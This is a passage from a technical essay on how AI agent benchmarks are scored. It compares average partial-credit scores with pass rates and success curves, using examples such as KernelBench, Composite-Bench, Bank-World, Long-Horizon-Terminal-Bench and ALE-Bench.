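An older design first averages the runs of each task and then counts tasks. If $\bar{x}_m$ is the average for task $m$, this gives

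$$S_{\text{task}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\bar{x}_m > \tau]$$

Two runs of a single task are enough to separate the two. Suppose an agent scores 0.2 on one run and 1.0 on the other, an average of 0.6:

| Threshold | Share of runs above it | Share of tasks above it, after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0% |

The area under both curves is 0.6, so the average score is the same. But after averaging, this agent has the same curve as one that scores 0.6 every time.

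The task-level curve also depends on the number of runs. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting full marks on each run of a task and otherwise gets 0, and it passes the task if its average score is above 0.9. With one run, its chance of passing is 50%. With two runs, both must succeed, so the chance is 25%. With ten runs, all ten must succeed, because nine successes give an average of exactly 0.9, and the chance is about 0.1%. The expected share of runs above 0.9 is 50% for any number of runs. Two laboratories could therefore test the same agent and publish very different task-level curves because one of them used more runs.

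Agarwal and colleagues recommend counting runs for this reason and because a single outlier then has less effect. With ten runs of each of 26 games, one run can move the run-level curve by at most 1/260, while one game can move the task-level curve by 1/26.

A task's average score is 1 only if the agent gets a perfect score on every run. At a threshold of 1, the task-level curve therefore shows the share of tasks that the agent never got wrong, provided that a score equal to the threshold counts as a success. That share is useful to know, but pass^k reports it more explicitly. The curve that counts runs is better suited to someone who plans to run an agent once per task.

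### Speedup curves

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and use. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, gave language models 250 pieces of working code written with the software library PyTorch and asked for faster replacements. A model can fail by writing incorrect code or by writing correct code that is slow. Their measure, $\text{fast}_p$, combines the two:

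$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{code } i \text{ is correct and more than } p \text{ times as fast as PyTorch}]$$

At $p = 0$ this is the share of programs that are correct, and at $p = 1$ it is the share that are also faster than PyTorch. Plotting it for every $p$ gives a success curve with speedup on the horizontal axis, where incorrect code counts as a speedup of 0.

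The curve depends on the choice of baseline and the hardware, but not on other models' results. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek R1's code beat PyTorch's default mode 12% of the time and its compiled mode 38% of the time. The compiled mode can be slower than the default mode on small kernels. On tasks that combine several operations, R1's code beat the default mode 36% of the time on one type of graphics processor and 47% on another.

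Several later benchmarks have adapted $\text{fast}_p$, mostly to take account of repeated attempts. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, let agents make up to 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench problems and kept the fastest valid kernel. Their curves show the share of problems on which this best kernel reached a speedup of at least $r$. (The name is nearly the same as in KernelBench, but the best of 40 attempts is not comparable with a single attempt.)

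They also fix the target, for example at twice PyTorch's speed, and plot the share of problems on which the model has reached it after each attempt. This shows when further attempts stop helping. With a simplified programming language and guidance about how much faster each kernel could get, GPT-5-mini eventually reached the target on 36% of the problems, and the share levelled off within ten attempts. Without this help, it had reached the target on almost none of the problems after 40 attempts.

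Curves that cross are hard to compare by eye, so Hari and colleagues calculate the signed area between them:

$$\int \big[P_A(r) - P_B(r)\big]\,dr$$

Here $P_A(r)$ and $P_B(r)$ are the heights of the two curves at a speedup of $r$. The signed area equals the difference between the two average speedups. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 received the same kind of guidance either in its prompt or through a program that led it from step to step. The curves crossed near a speedup of 1.5, and the signed area was 0.87 in favour of the prompt. This figure gives the size of the average lead but does not show that the curves crossed. It is also sensitive to extreme values. Over 59 problems, an average lead of 0.87 adds up to about 51, and a single extremely fast kernel could account for all of it.

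A related extension asks how likely a model is to succeed in $k$ tries. KernelBench already had a version of this. DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch on 4% of the tasks with combined operations in one try, and on 37% when the researchers kept the best of 100. Cui, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *HPC-Bench*, apply the idea to scientific and engineering programs. They generate $N$ candidates per task and count the number $c$ that are correct and fast enough. The chance that a random selection of $k$ candidates includes at least one of these is

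$$\text{Fast@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

If three of ten candidates qualify, a single random pick succeeds 30% of the time, and at least one of three random picks succeeds 1 − 35/120, or about 71%, of the time. Even with three picks, the curve falls steeply as the threshold rises. For programs that run on a single processor core, Claude Sonnet 4.5's Fast@3 was 0.72 when the code had to be at least as fast as the original, and 0.17 when it had to be at least 1.5 times as fast.

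Cui and colleagues report a second measure, Speedup@$k$, which is the expected speedup of the best of $k$ candidates, counting a speedup below the threshold $p$ as 0. It equals $p$ times the height of the Fast@$k$ curve at $p$, plus the area under the curve to the right of $p$.

### Speedups on a logarithmic axis

The area under a speedup curve is the arithmetic mean of the speedups, which a few huge values can dominate. Many benchmarks therefore report the geometric mean, the $N$th root of the product of all $N$ speedups. If every speedup is at least 1, the logarithm of the geometric mean is the area under the curve drawn with a logarithmic horizontal axis.

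Let $x = \log_2 p$, so that each unit to the right is a doubling of speed. A task with speedup $s_i$ succeeds at every threshold from $x = 0$ up to $x = \log_2 s_i$, and therefore contributes a rectangle of that width. Averaging over the tasks gives

$$\int_0^\infty S(2^x)\,dx = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 s_i = \log_2\big(s_1 s_2 \cdots s_N\big)^{1/N}$$

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the geometric mean. For example, speedups of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give a curve with a height of 75% over the first doubling, 50% over the second and 25% over the third. The area under the curve is 1.5 doublings, so the geometric mean is $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.83. The arithmetic mean is 3.75.

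A speedup below 1 has a negative logarithm, so including such tasks means subtracting the area between the curve and the 100% line to the left of $x = 0$. This area can be larger than the area under the curve to the right of $x = 0$. For example, GPT-5-mini without help had a geometric mean speedup of 0.40 in the tests by Hari and colleagues. Incorrect code has an even larger effect, because a single speedup of 0 makes the geometric mean 0.

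*AscendGYM* (Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, 2026), a benchmark for speeding up kernels on Huawei's Ascend chips, avoids the difficulty by keeping the original program whenever an agent finds nothing better. Every speedup is then at least 1, so the identity holds exactly. About 70% of the combinations of model and agent software had a geometric mean speedup below 1.2, or an area below about 0.26 doublings.

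The benchmark's main score also rewards finding improvements early in the agent's budget of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Doubling the speed earns 100 points at the start of the budget and 50 at the end. The score equals 50 times the final number of doublings plus 50 times the average number of doublings over the budget. The second part is the area under a curve of progress against tokens spent.

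### Overlap curves in computer vision

The overlap score in visual tracking is the area that the tracker's box $T$ shares with the correct box $G$, divided by the total area that the two boxes cover:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{area of } G \cap T}{\text{area of } G \cup T}$$

In object tracking, the success curve is called a success plot, and it shows the share of frames above each overlap threshold. Researchers still use it, although Čehovin and colleagues proved that the area under it equals the average overlap. *Tracking Reflected Objects* (2024), a benchmark for tracking objects reflected in mirrors and other surfaces, describes ranking trackers by this area as the usual practice.

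Many tracking papers had instead counted a frame as a success if the overlap was above 0.5, a rule they took from object detection. Under this rule, a square of exactly the right size fails if the tracker draws it a third of its width too far to the side, because the overlap is then only 0.5. Čehovin and colleagues considered the threshold too high for general use, especially for objects that bend or change shape. When they ran 16 trackers on 25 videos, some rankings at a threshold of 0.1 differed from those at 0.5. They recommend the average overlap for general comparisons, together with a count of how often the tracker loses the object and needs a restart.

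Tracking researchers also draw a precision plot, which shows the share of frames in which the centres of the two boxes are within a threshold distance of each other. The curve rises to the right as the threshold increases. Here the curve has an advantage over the average, because once a tracker has lost the object, the average distance depends on where its box happens to end up. On the precision plot, a lost frame is a failure at every reasonable threshold, however far away the box is.

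The main measure in COCO, a widely used benchmark for detecting objects in photographs, is an average over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The result at each threshold also takes false alarms into account, so it is not a plain pass rate. A benchmark for agents could, however, average its pass rates at the same ten thresholds. A task score of 0.72 would then earn 0.5, because it reaches five of the ten. A score below 0.50 would earn nothing, and a score of 0.95 or more would earn full credit.

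## What does the average score hide?

The average score doesn't show how many tasks a model finished. A model can average 0.7 by finishing 70% of the tasks and getting nowhere on the rest, or by taking every task 70% of the way. If $p$ is the full-pass rate and $m$ is the average score on the unfinished tasks, then

$$\bar{R} = p + (1 - p)\,m$$

because a share $p$ of the tasks score 1 each and the remaining share averages $m$. Anyone who knows the average and the full-pass rate can therefore work out how far the model got on the tasks it did not finish:

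$$m = \frac{\bar{R} - p}{1 - p}$$

In some of Lai and colleagues' office tasks, an agent had to find and fix an outdated or wrong entry in a workspace. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.3-Codex both averaged about 0.676 on these tasks, but o3 fully passed 33.7% of them and Codex only 13.0%. The formula gives an average score on failed tasks of 0.51 for o3 and 0.63 for Codex.

The formula works only if completed tasks, and no others, score 1. Some designers make sure of this. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, a task gets the maximum score only if the robot meets every requirement.

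The same equation can be written in terms of the score a model loses:

$$1 - \bar{R} = (1 - p)(1 - m)$$

A model with a higher $p$ and a higher $m$ than another must also have a higher average. The average and the full-pass rate can therefore rank two models differently only if the one that finishes fewer tasks scores higher, on average, on the tasks it leaves unfinished. The two rankings often agree. In Anthropic's figures for one release of OSWorld 2.0, as Vellum reproduces them, Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Fable 5 rank in that order on both average score (77.9%, 75.4% and 72.9%) and full passes (41.7%, 39.6% and 36.1%).

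A reader who has only the average can sometimes put limits on $p$. In a robot test in *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (2026), a robot has to move four objects, and the last fifth of the score is a bonus for moving all of them. A failed run can therefore score at most 0.8, which gives

$$5\bar{R} - 4 \;\le\; p \;\le\; \bar{R}$$

An average of 0.96 means that the robot finished between 80% and 96% of its runs. But an average of 0.64 could mean that it finished anywhere from 0% to 64%, since a robot that lifts all four objects and places none scores 0.64 every time. If a benchmark has no bonus for finishing and near misses can score almost 1, a model could average 0.95 without finishing anything.

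### Composite-Bench

Composite (2026), a company that sells browser agents to professionals, published Composite-Bench in July 2026. Agents attempt 100 tasks in small mock business applications, 20 of each of five kinds: planning a week's work, planning under rules buried in a long handbook, merging duplicate records, choosing a route, and gathering information on a budget. An exact solver found the best possible answer to every task, and a model succeeds only if it matches that optimum on its single attempt. The task score measures how close it came, from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for an optimal answer.

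| Model | Tasks solved, of 100 (95% interval) | Average score | Average on unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74 (65–82) | 0.965 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 (64–81) | 0.967 | 0.88 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 (53–72) | 0.936 | 0.83 |
| Kimi-K3 | 31 (23–41) | 0.799 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27 (19–36) | 0.704 | 0.59 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 26 (18–35) | 0.713 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 (12–27) | 0.745 | 0.69 |
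| Grok-4.5 | 9 (5–16) | 0.728 | 0.70 |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it if both cover the same tasks. Composite-Bench also has 20 number puzzles, deliberately too hard to solve, which the company scores separately. Fable 5 scored 0.471 on them. If its average included those puzzles, it could not exceed (100 + 20 × 0.471) / 120 = 0.912, even with full marks on the other 100 tasks. Its published average is 0.965, so it must leave the puzzles out.

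GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok-4.5 have almost the same average, but Sol solved twice as many tasks. Partial credit made up most of the difference, as Grok averaged 0.70 on the 91 tasks it did not solve. Composite notes that Grok's answers look finished but usually are not. In 7% of its attempts, Grok reached at least 95% of the possible quality without reaching the optimum. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the lowest average of the eight models but solved more tasks than MiniMax, Sol or Grok.

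Some of these differences are too small to trust. Composite treats gaps of less than about 10 percentage points in the share of tasks solved as ties, and Sol's lead over Grok and Gemini's lead over Sol are both 9 points. Gemini's lead over Grok is 18 points, and their intervals do not overlap, so this pair is the best evidence in the table that averages can mislead about completion. Grok solved only a third as many tasks as Gemini, but its average is 0.024 higher. Composite gives no intervals for the averages, so Grok's higher average may be due to chance, but even equal averages would not show the 18-point gap.

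The average also doesn't show what kind of work went unfinished. Kimi-K3 solved only one of the 40 planning tasks. It earned 79.9 points in total, and at most 60 of those came from the other 60 tasks, so it must have averaged at least about 0.5 points per planning task.

Composite has a commercial interest in showing that browser work is hard and that the company knows how to measure it. It has published its test software and practice tasks but keeps the scored tasks private, so outsiders cannot fully check the results. Its definition of success is also very strict. When the company replayed professionals' work in similar environments, the median results in two groups were 0.80 and 0.89 of the optimum. A weekly plan worth 95% of the best plan is probably good enough for most offices, so a task counted as unsolved may still have a useful answer.

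### Bank-World

In Bank-World, the set of simulated banking tasks by Rupawalla, partial credit is much rarer. Four models made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks without a conversation and 25 tasks with one, so each model has 200 attempts per setting. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the marker, the results were:

| Setting | Model | Average score | Zero | Partial credit | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
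| No conversation | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 71 | 19 | 110 |
| No conversation | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 95 | 28 | 77 |
| No conversation | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 112 | 4 | 84 |
| No conversation | Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 121 | 11 | 68 |
| Conversation | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 91 | 21 | 88 |
| Conversation | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 96 | 31 | 73 |
| Conversation | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 112 | 3 | 85 |
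| Conversation | Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 114 | 13 | 73 |

Only 130 of the 1,600 attempts, about 8%, earned partial credit, mainly because failing a mandatory requirement sets the whole score to zero. The averages are therefore fairly close to the full-pass rates. Partial credit adds 0.145 to Gemini's average on the conversation tasks, the largest increase in the table. It adds 0.638 to Grok-4.5's average in Composite-Bench.

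With this marker, the same model leads on both measures in each setting, but the two measures rank some lower-placed models differently. On tasks without a conversation, Gemini has a higher average than Opus despite seven fewer full passes. Gemini's 28 partly successful attempts averaged about 0.91 each, totaling 25.6 points, while Opus had four such attempts, totaling 3.6 points. That 22-point difference more than makes up for Gemini's seven fewer full passes. On the conversation tasks, Gemini also has a higher average than Sol (0.510 against 0.439), even though Sol has 12 more full passes.

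When Opus 5.5 marks the conversation tasks, Gemini leads on the average score by 0.005, but Opus still has the most full passes. One verdict could produce a lead that small. Changing a verdict on a mandatory requirement can raise an attempt's score from 0 to about 0.9, which adds 0.0045 to an average over 200 attempts. Under the original marker, Opus was 15 full passes ahead of Gemini, so a few changed verdicts would not have removed its lead.

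None of this establishes which model is better at banking. The 95% intervals for the averages are wide. On the tasks without a conversation, for example, they run from 0.363 to 0.662 for Gemini and from 0.282 to 0.596 for Opus. Rupawalla found the differences on the conversation tasks inconclusive.

Average scores and full passes conflict most clearly on single tasks. In one conversation task, the agent must fund the permitted part of a seasonal loan and refer the remaining requests to the right people. Gemini averaged 0.922 over eight attempts without a full pass, while Opus averaged 0.856 and fully passed four times.

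### Why averages bunch together

A model's lost score is the share of tasks it leaves unfinished multiplied by the average score missing from each. Both shrink as models improve, so the lost score shrinks faster than either. Suppose one model finishes 60% of its tasks and averages 0.8 on the rest, and a better model finishes 80% and averages 0.9 on the rest. Their full-pass rates are 20 points apart, but their average scores are 0.92 and 0.98. In Composite-Bench, Claude Fable 5 solved 11 more tasks than GLM-5.2, but their average scores differ by only 0.029. The difference is easier to see in the lost scores, which are 0.064 for GLM and 0.035 for Fable.

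Models that are far from full marks can also have similar average scores but different full-pass rates. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 averaged 49.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 48.9%, while their full-pass rates were 13.0% and 18.2%. The strong agents' averages ranged from 41% to 54%, and their full-pass rates from 8% to 20%. *OSWorld 2.0* describes the averages as a tight band compared with the full-pass rates, but this is true only in relative terms, because the two ranges are about equally wide in percentage points.

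Organizations that track the benchmark disagree about which number to put first. Epoch AI charts the full-pass rate. Steel.dev, a company that keeps a leaderboard of published results, ranks by average score because it finds that the average separates systems much better when few of them finish any tasks. This argument is fair for weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 completed only nine and five of the 108 tasks, but their average scores were far apart, at 41.5% and 22.3%.

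The average can also rise when the number of finished tasks does not. According to Steel.dev's figures, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33.9% and completed ten tasks with medium reasoning. With maximum reasoning, it averaged 41.5% and completed nine, though a difference of one task is noise. The cost of the run rose from about $1,550 to $2,410.

Two agents can have similar average scores and full-pass rates even if one scores zero on many more tasks. When Opus 4.7 could take only one action per step, it averaged 49.1% and fully passed 13.9% of tasks, close to GPT-5.5's 49.5% and 13.0%. But in *OSWorld 2.0*'s analysis of the agents' behaviour, Opus scored zero on 31% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 19%. Opus must therefore have got further on the tasks where it earned partial credit. The rest of the success curve would show this difference.

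Easy checks are another reason for bunching. Suppose a share $e$ of each task's weight goes to checks that every model passes, and $h$ is a model's score on the remaining checks. The task score is then

$$R = e + (1 - e)\,h$$

With $e = 0.7$, a model that gets 0.2 on the hard checks scores 0.76 overall, and one that gets 0.6 scores 0.88. The easy checks raise both scores and shrink the gap from 0.40 to 0.12. They don't change the full-pass rate, because full marks still require passing every hard check.

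Easy checks may explain some of the results that Lai and colleagues obtained. On the tasks they class as workflow completion, all seven models averaged between 0.84 and 0.87, but their full-pass rates ranged from 28.8% to 42.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest full-pass rate and the third-highest average. (In the extreme case, a check already passes before the agent has done anything.)

Designers can limit the influence of easy checks by grouping them. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that collect and organize information from the web, each task has several checkpoints made up of smaller steps. Suppose an agent gets all nine steps of one checkpoint right and one of the three steps of another. Counting steps gives 10/12, or 0.83. Averaging the fraction completed at each checkpoint gives 0.67, and counting only complete checkpoints gives 0.50. Two benchmarks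 that report "partial credit" may therefore give the same work quite different averages. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* uses both of the stricter methods.

### When the average is the better summary

The average has three advantages over a pass rate. It needs no threshold, so nobody has to defend choosing 0.75 over 0.8. A change in any task's score changes the average, but it changes a pass rate only if the score crosses the threshold. The average also gives credit for partial progress, which matters most when tasks are so hard that almost no model finishes them. On the number puzzles in Composite-Bench, the eight models found no perfect answer in 160 attempts, so they would all tie at zero on a full-pass rate. Their average scores ranged from 0.062 for MiniMax-M3 to 0.471 for Claude Fable 5.

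Partial credit can also distinguish a small mistake from an expensive one. In a Bank-World task about financing equipment, the agents had to update a loan file and pay two suppliers. In seven of eight attempts, Gemini overwrote a note and lost the record that supporting documents were already attached. Opus lost the note every time and also overpaid the suppliers by $21,320 in five attempts. Their full-pass counts are almost the same, at one and zero out of eight, but their average scores are 0.939 and 0.116.

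These advantages matter when unfinished work is useful roughly in proportion to its score. This is plausible when an agent speeds up a program, since every second saved is useful, and when a person will complete the agent's draft anyway. A scale with a natural top and bottom also helps, because without those limits a few extreme scores can dominate the average.

The case is much weaker for work that is useless or harmful until it is completely right. In another of Rupawalla's tasks, an agent has to divide $40,000 among three business partners. In fifteen attempts, the agent paid out exactly $40,000 but gave one partner $165 too much and the other two too little. It had read the records, valued the assets correctly and made the payments, so it might get most of the marks on a simple checklist. The bank would still have to discover the error, recover the money and explain the mistake to three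 customers.

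## What does a single pass rate hide?

A pass rate doesn't show how far the failed attempts fell short of the threshold, or how far the successful ones went past it. If the target is to double a program's speed, a twofold speedup counts the same as a fiftyfold one. This detail matters most when nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, because a pass-or-fail task can rank two models only if one passes and the other fails.

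A task that $k$ of $M$ models pass separates $k(M-k)$ pairs of models. Seventeen models make 136 pairs. A task that eight of them pass separates 72 pairs, a task that only one passes separates 16, and a task that all or none pass separates zero. Pass rates therefore rank models best on tasks of medium difficulty.

### When almost every attempt fails

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of long terminal tasks by Li and colleagues, was very hard for the models they tested. Its 46 tasks include finding bugs in a processor design, repairing software that measures floods from satellite images, and playing Super Mario. Each agent has 90 minutes per task. Most of the credit comes from hidden tests with harder inputs than the ones the agent can see, so an agent cannot score well by fitting its program to the visible examples. In games, a check can give credit for the share of levels the agent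 wins.

Seventeen models attempted each task once, which makes 782 attempts. The counts that Li and colleagues report give several points on the success curve for all the attempts together:

| Threshold | Attempts that reach it | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 541 | 69.2% |
| 0.50 | 223 | 28.5% |
| 0.75 | 140 | 17.9% |
| 0.85 | 118 | 15.1% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 25 | 3.2% |

At a threshold of 0.95, 6.4% of the attempts pass. Another 62.8% earn partial credit of at least 0.05, and the remaining 30.8% score below 0.05. Ninety attempts are near misses, scoring between 0.75 and 0.95, almost twice as many as the 50 that pass. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 would more than double the pass rate.

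Ten of the 17 models never got full marks, so they tie at zero on the full-pass rate. Grok 4.5 earned nine of the 25 full passes. With the pass threshold lowered to 0.95, it passed 13 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 passed seven each, and no other model passed more than three. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 still had no passes at this threshold, but Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and had five near misses, the best at 0.94, while Grok 4.20 averaged only 0.10.

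The partial scores also helped explain the failures. Li and colleagues classified 660 attempts that scored below 0.95. In 518 of them (79%), the agent was still working when its time ran out. These attempts were mostly far from finished, with each model's average score on them between 0.10 and 0.35. More time would probably have raised the scores, but there is no reason to think a few more minutes would have been enough for most of these agents to finish.

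In another 124 attempts, the agent stopped early on its own. Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.51 when it did this, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.11. A pass rate would count both as failures, although one model tended to stop halfway and the other near the beginning. Fourteen of the early stops scored at least 0.75, and Li and colleagues interpret these as cases where the agent wrongly believed it had finished. But seven of the 17 models stopped early on the same legal task, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, so the task's instructions or hidden tests may be part of the explanation.

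### Does breaking a tie give the right order?

Li and colleagues conclude that partial credit is "necessary" to rank models at this level of difficulty. A full-pass rate indeed cannot rank ten models that all score zero, but almost any finer-grained score would break the tie, even a random one. To show that the partial-credit ranking is better, Li and colleagues would need evidence that it reflects a lasting difference between the models.

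The average scores below come from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, a paper about training a terminal agent, except for the two Grok models, whose averages come from Li and colleagues:

| Model | Tasks passed at 0.95, of 46 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 | 0.51 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1 | 0.316 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0.307 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0.279 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0.272 |
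| GLM-5.1 | 2 | 0.267 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0.255 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2 | 0.215 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

Some of these gaps are tiny. GLM-5.2 leads DeepSeek by 0.009, which is about 0.4 points of credit over all 46 tasks. One attempt that went a little better could have reversed them. By contrast, Kimi K2.6 leads Grok 4.20 by about 0.155, or seven points of credit, and that is harder to dismiss as luck. Partial credit therefore seems to break the tie between these two models correctly, while the order of the models in the middle of the table remains in doubt. (GPT-5.3-Codex also used different agent software from the others, so its place in the table is not purely a result of the model.)

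Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between the pass rate and the average score was 0.74, where 1 means that the two measures give the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Tied pass rates explain little of the disagreement. If the average had only broken the ties at 0.95, the correlation would have been about 0.98. The average must therefore have reversed the order of some models that the pass rate had separated, though the correlation cannot show which order was right.

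Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that the average measures something real. They tested five versions of one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which differed only in their further training. The versions averaged 18.9%, 20.3%, 23.6%, 25.4% and 27.9% on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. They came in the same order on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate benchmark of shorter tasks with pass-or-fail scoring, with 43.8%, 47.2%, 49.4%, 59.9% and 64.0%. If the two measures were unrelated, the chance of the orders matching would be 1 in 120. The models with similar averages in the table above passed at most two tasks each, so the pass rate on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench would barely have shown this improvement.

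That agreement doesn't hold for all comparisons between different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower than the best of the five versions on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (51.5% against 64.0%) but higher on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench (37.3% against 27.9%). The reversal could reflect a real difference in ability on long tasks. It could also come from the Qwen model's training, which rewarded passing more checks and used the same agent software as the tests.

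A partial score at the end of a time limit also depends on speed. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* tested 15 mostly newer models with a three-hour limit and graded their work every 30 minutes. The average score rose from 0.29 at 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. The time per step ranged from 23 seconds for MiniMax M3 to 141 seconds for Hunyuan Hy4, and agents spent between 48% and 76% of each attempt waiting for the model to respond. With a one-hour limit, Hy4 would have ranked ninth by tasks passed instead of fourth. A partial score can therefore be low because the model responds slowly, even if each of its steps is good. Someone who needs the work within an hour may want to count slowness against the model, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could finish the job with more time.

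The second version of the benchmark also shows that the need for partial credit depends on the models. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.95 on 37 of 77 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 32, Kimi K3 on 17, and Hy4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 15 each. The top two models averaged 0.69 and 0.67, so the pass rate separates them at least as clearly as the average does. Partial credit is still useful for weaker models and for the 24 tasks that no model passed.

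On 30 of the new tasks, agents had to rebuild a program from examples of its behaviour. The average full-pass rate was 22.1%, while the average partial-credit score was 65.3%. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* describes the difference as useful progress that pass-or-fail scoring would discard, though that progress may be of little use to someone who needs a working replacement.

Some of the original failures may have been caused by flaws in the benchmark. The second version fixed errors in the original tasks and graders, including configuration errors that had stopped some tasks from producing scores. Partial credit does not correct the score when a broken grader returns zero for good work.

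### When almost every attempt succeeds

Contests with no perfect answer are useful for studying the opposite problem. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 such programming contests from the Japanese site AtCoder. In one, a program has to choose a set of deliveries and plan the shortest route for picking up and dropping off all of them. Nobody knows the best route, so contestants keep improving their programs, and the best score wins. ALE-Bench converts an agent's rank among the human contestants into a performance rating for each contest, usually between 0 and 3,500.

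In 2025, none of the 12 models in the paper's main comparison reached a performance of 2,000 on any problem, so a pass rate at that threshold would have tied them all at zero. Their average performance still ranged from 563 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 1,044 for OpenAI's o3, against a human average of 1,260. By late 2026, five models beat the median human contestant on 39 of the 40 problems.

A lower threshold is even less informative. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* page reduces each result to whether the judge accepted the program, which measures whether it worked but not how well it competed. The small model o4-mini scores 0.98 on this measure, slightly more than Claude Fable 5 at 0.96. In the tests by Imajuku and colleagues, however, o4-mini's average performance was only 841.

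Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published results to find out how much information such thresholds discard. On ALE-Bench, they had results for 145 models and divided the top ten into statistically distinguishable groups. Starting with the best model, they went down the ranking and began a new group whenever a model was significantly worse than the leader of the current group.

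The significance test shuffles the models' names within each task. If the models were equally good, their names would be interchangeable, so the shuffled results show how large a gap can arise by chance. The test limits the chance of even one false split to about 5%. Two models in the same group may still differ in ability, but the benchmark has too little data to show it.

The official contest performance divided the top ten into three groups. When Dong and colleagues counted only whether a program beat the median human, the top ten formed one group. They still formed one group under a third score, which gave partial credit below the median human's level and nothing extra above it. This is expected, because a model that beats the median human on 39 of 40 problems already has an average of 0.975 from those problems, and partial credit on the last one can add at most 0.025.

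A fourth score kept rising above the reference, up to a limit of 3, and separated the top ten into three groups again. The success curve shows where the missing information was. Let 0 be a weak baseline and 1 the reference. The average score is then the area under the curve from 0 to 3, which has two parts:

$$\bar{s} = \int_0^1 S(\tau)\,d\tau + \int_1^3 S(\tau)\,d\tau$$

A score capped at the reference includes only the first part, which is nearly the same for all the best models because their curves stay close to 100% up to 1. These models differ mostly in the second part. Dong and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the first part with the plain pass rate $S(1)$ while keeping the credit above the reference, and found that all three groups remained.

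Recent benchmarks still often cap scores at the reference. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), agents improve a piece of engineering work within a time limit, and the score runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at an estimated ceiling. Some of these ceilings may be too low, and the cap would then discard real improvements. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune machine learning experiments, limits scores to between −1 and 1 so that a task whose baseline and reference are close together doesn't dominate the average. It also reports a separate measure that can exceed 100%, which shows when an agent beats the reference.

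### Why not raise the bar?

The usual response to a benchmark that has become too easy is to make it harder. Dong and colleagues tested one version of this by keeping ALE-Bench's problems and changing the threshold. They compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later, and counted the groups among the top ten of each set:

| Scoring rule | Groups, earlier models | Groups, later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
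|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| One bar chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| A bar on each task that half the earlier models pass | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| Six bars on each task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Clipped log-ratio | 2 | 3 | 0% |

A pass threshold set at the contest winner's score separates some of the later models, but 89% of the earlier ones get zero on every task. The threshold chosen to separate the earlier models no longer separates the later ones. Setting a different threshold for each task does not help either, because each threshold still measures performance near one level, which models have either already passed or not yet reached.

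Six bars per task work better than one because a run earns credit for each bar it clears. If all the bars count equally, the average score is the mean of the six pass rates, as it would be in a benchmark with six equally weighted checks. Models can then differ at the low bars or the high ones. The more bars a designer adds, the closer the result comes to a continuous score.

This evidence has limits. Because the test has only 40 tasks, Dong and colleagues consider it safe to say that the clipped score shows at least two groups, but the third depends on how the test is calibrated. They also reconstructed the release dates of 63 of the later models, though the groups stayed the same when they used only the 32 with verifiable dates. They did not test a harder benchmark in the usual sense, which would have new tasks as well as a higher bar.

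### The clipped log-ratio

The score that Dong and colleagues propose compares three quantities: the agent's result $J$, a baseline $J_{\text{base}}$ and a reference $J_{\text{ref}}$. An acceptance check $G$ is 1 if the result is valid and 0 if it is not. For a measure where higher is better, such as speedup, the task score is

$$s = G \cdot \min\left(3,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

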